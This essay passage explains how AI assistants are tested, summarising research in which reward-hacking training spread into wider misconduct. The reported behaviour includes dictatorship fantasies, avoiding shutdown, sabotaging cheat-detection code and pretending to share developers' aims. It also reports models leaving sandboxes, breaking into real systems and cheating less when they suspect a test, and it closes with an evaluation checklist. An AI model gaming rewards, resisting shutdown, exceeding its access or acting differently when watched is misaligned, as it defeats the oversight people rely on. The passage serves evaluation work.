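An assistant's reasons matter because they help to predict what it will do in situations that haven't been tested. In those that have, a clinic manager could fairly care only that the appointments go to the right people. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. But all these tests observe only what a model writes or does, so they make a facsimile of competence harder to sustain without ruling it out. Research on models' internal workings can't yet confirm that a verdict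 rests on the morally relevant facts. May does not think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

### Misconduct that spreads

A tester who finds reward hacking in one task should look for misconduct in unrelated ones. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 1,000 harmless examples of gaming a grader, in tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. After this training, one of the models, GPT-4.1, wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

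MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found something similar under more realistic conditions, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses in training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims. In 12% of trials, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing it only in chats would have missed the problem.

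Three remedies worked in that study: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time. The explanation may be the same as for the insecure code that users requested for a class. If a model has permission to cheat, its cheating is not evidence that it is the kind of model that breaks rules.

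Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide misconduct until a particular cue appears in the context, so a model that still misbehaves may pass the standard tests. The tests are therefore worth repeating with prompts that resemble the original training tasks.

### Models that suspect a test

All these tests rely on an agent behaving the same way under test as in use. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. The model went outside a deliberately weakened sandbox for credentials or files in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). But it said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and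 Anthropic said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Counting only the suspicions a model voices understates the problem, since Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested. For Mythos 5.2, the company also examined the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit showed awareness of being tested that was connected to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for doing little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

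One way to find out is to run the same scenario with and without a cue that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In an environment that tempted the model to cheat, it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. If a model cheated 7% of the time when it suspected a test and 34% otherwise, a test that it recognised nine times out of ten would show a rate of about 10%.

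Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because a model that treats real people as part of an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

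More realistic tests help, but a tester can't be sure that the model treats them as real, so it also helps to check records of ordinary use. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. A clinic could check its assistant's real bookings in the same way.

### Checklist

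| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Cases with known verdicts | The formula disagrees with the theory, above all where rival theories part |
| Best policy in a small model | It collects reward by avoiding a norm or harming someone |
| Other measures of the same thing | The signal follows something irrelevant, such as message length, more closely |
| Human judgments kept out of training | They get worse while the reward keeps rising |
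| Changed incentives | The agent gives way for less than the formula implies |
| Swapped partners | It treats people worse when they can't retaliate |
| New environment | It repeats the usual act where that act does harm |
| Reversed labels | It keeps choosing the same symbol after the meanings change |
| Relevant and irrelevant changes | Its decision changes with the weekday, or ignores a patient's pain |
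| Unrelated tasks | Cheating in one task comes with misconduct in others |
| A cue that this is a test | Its behaviour changes when the cue appears |
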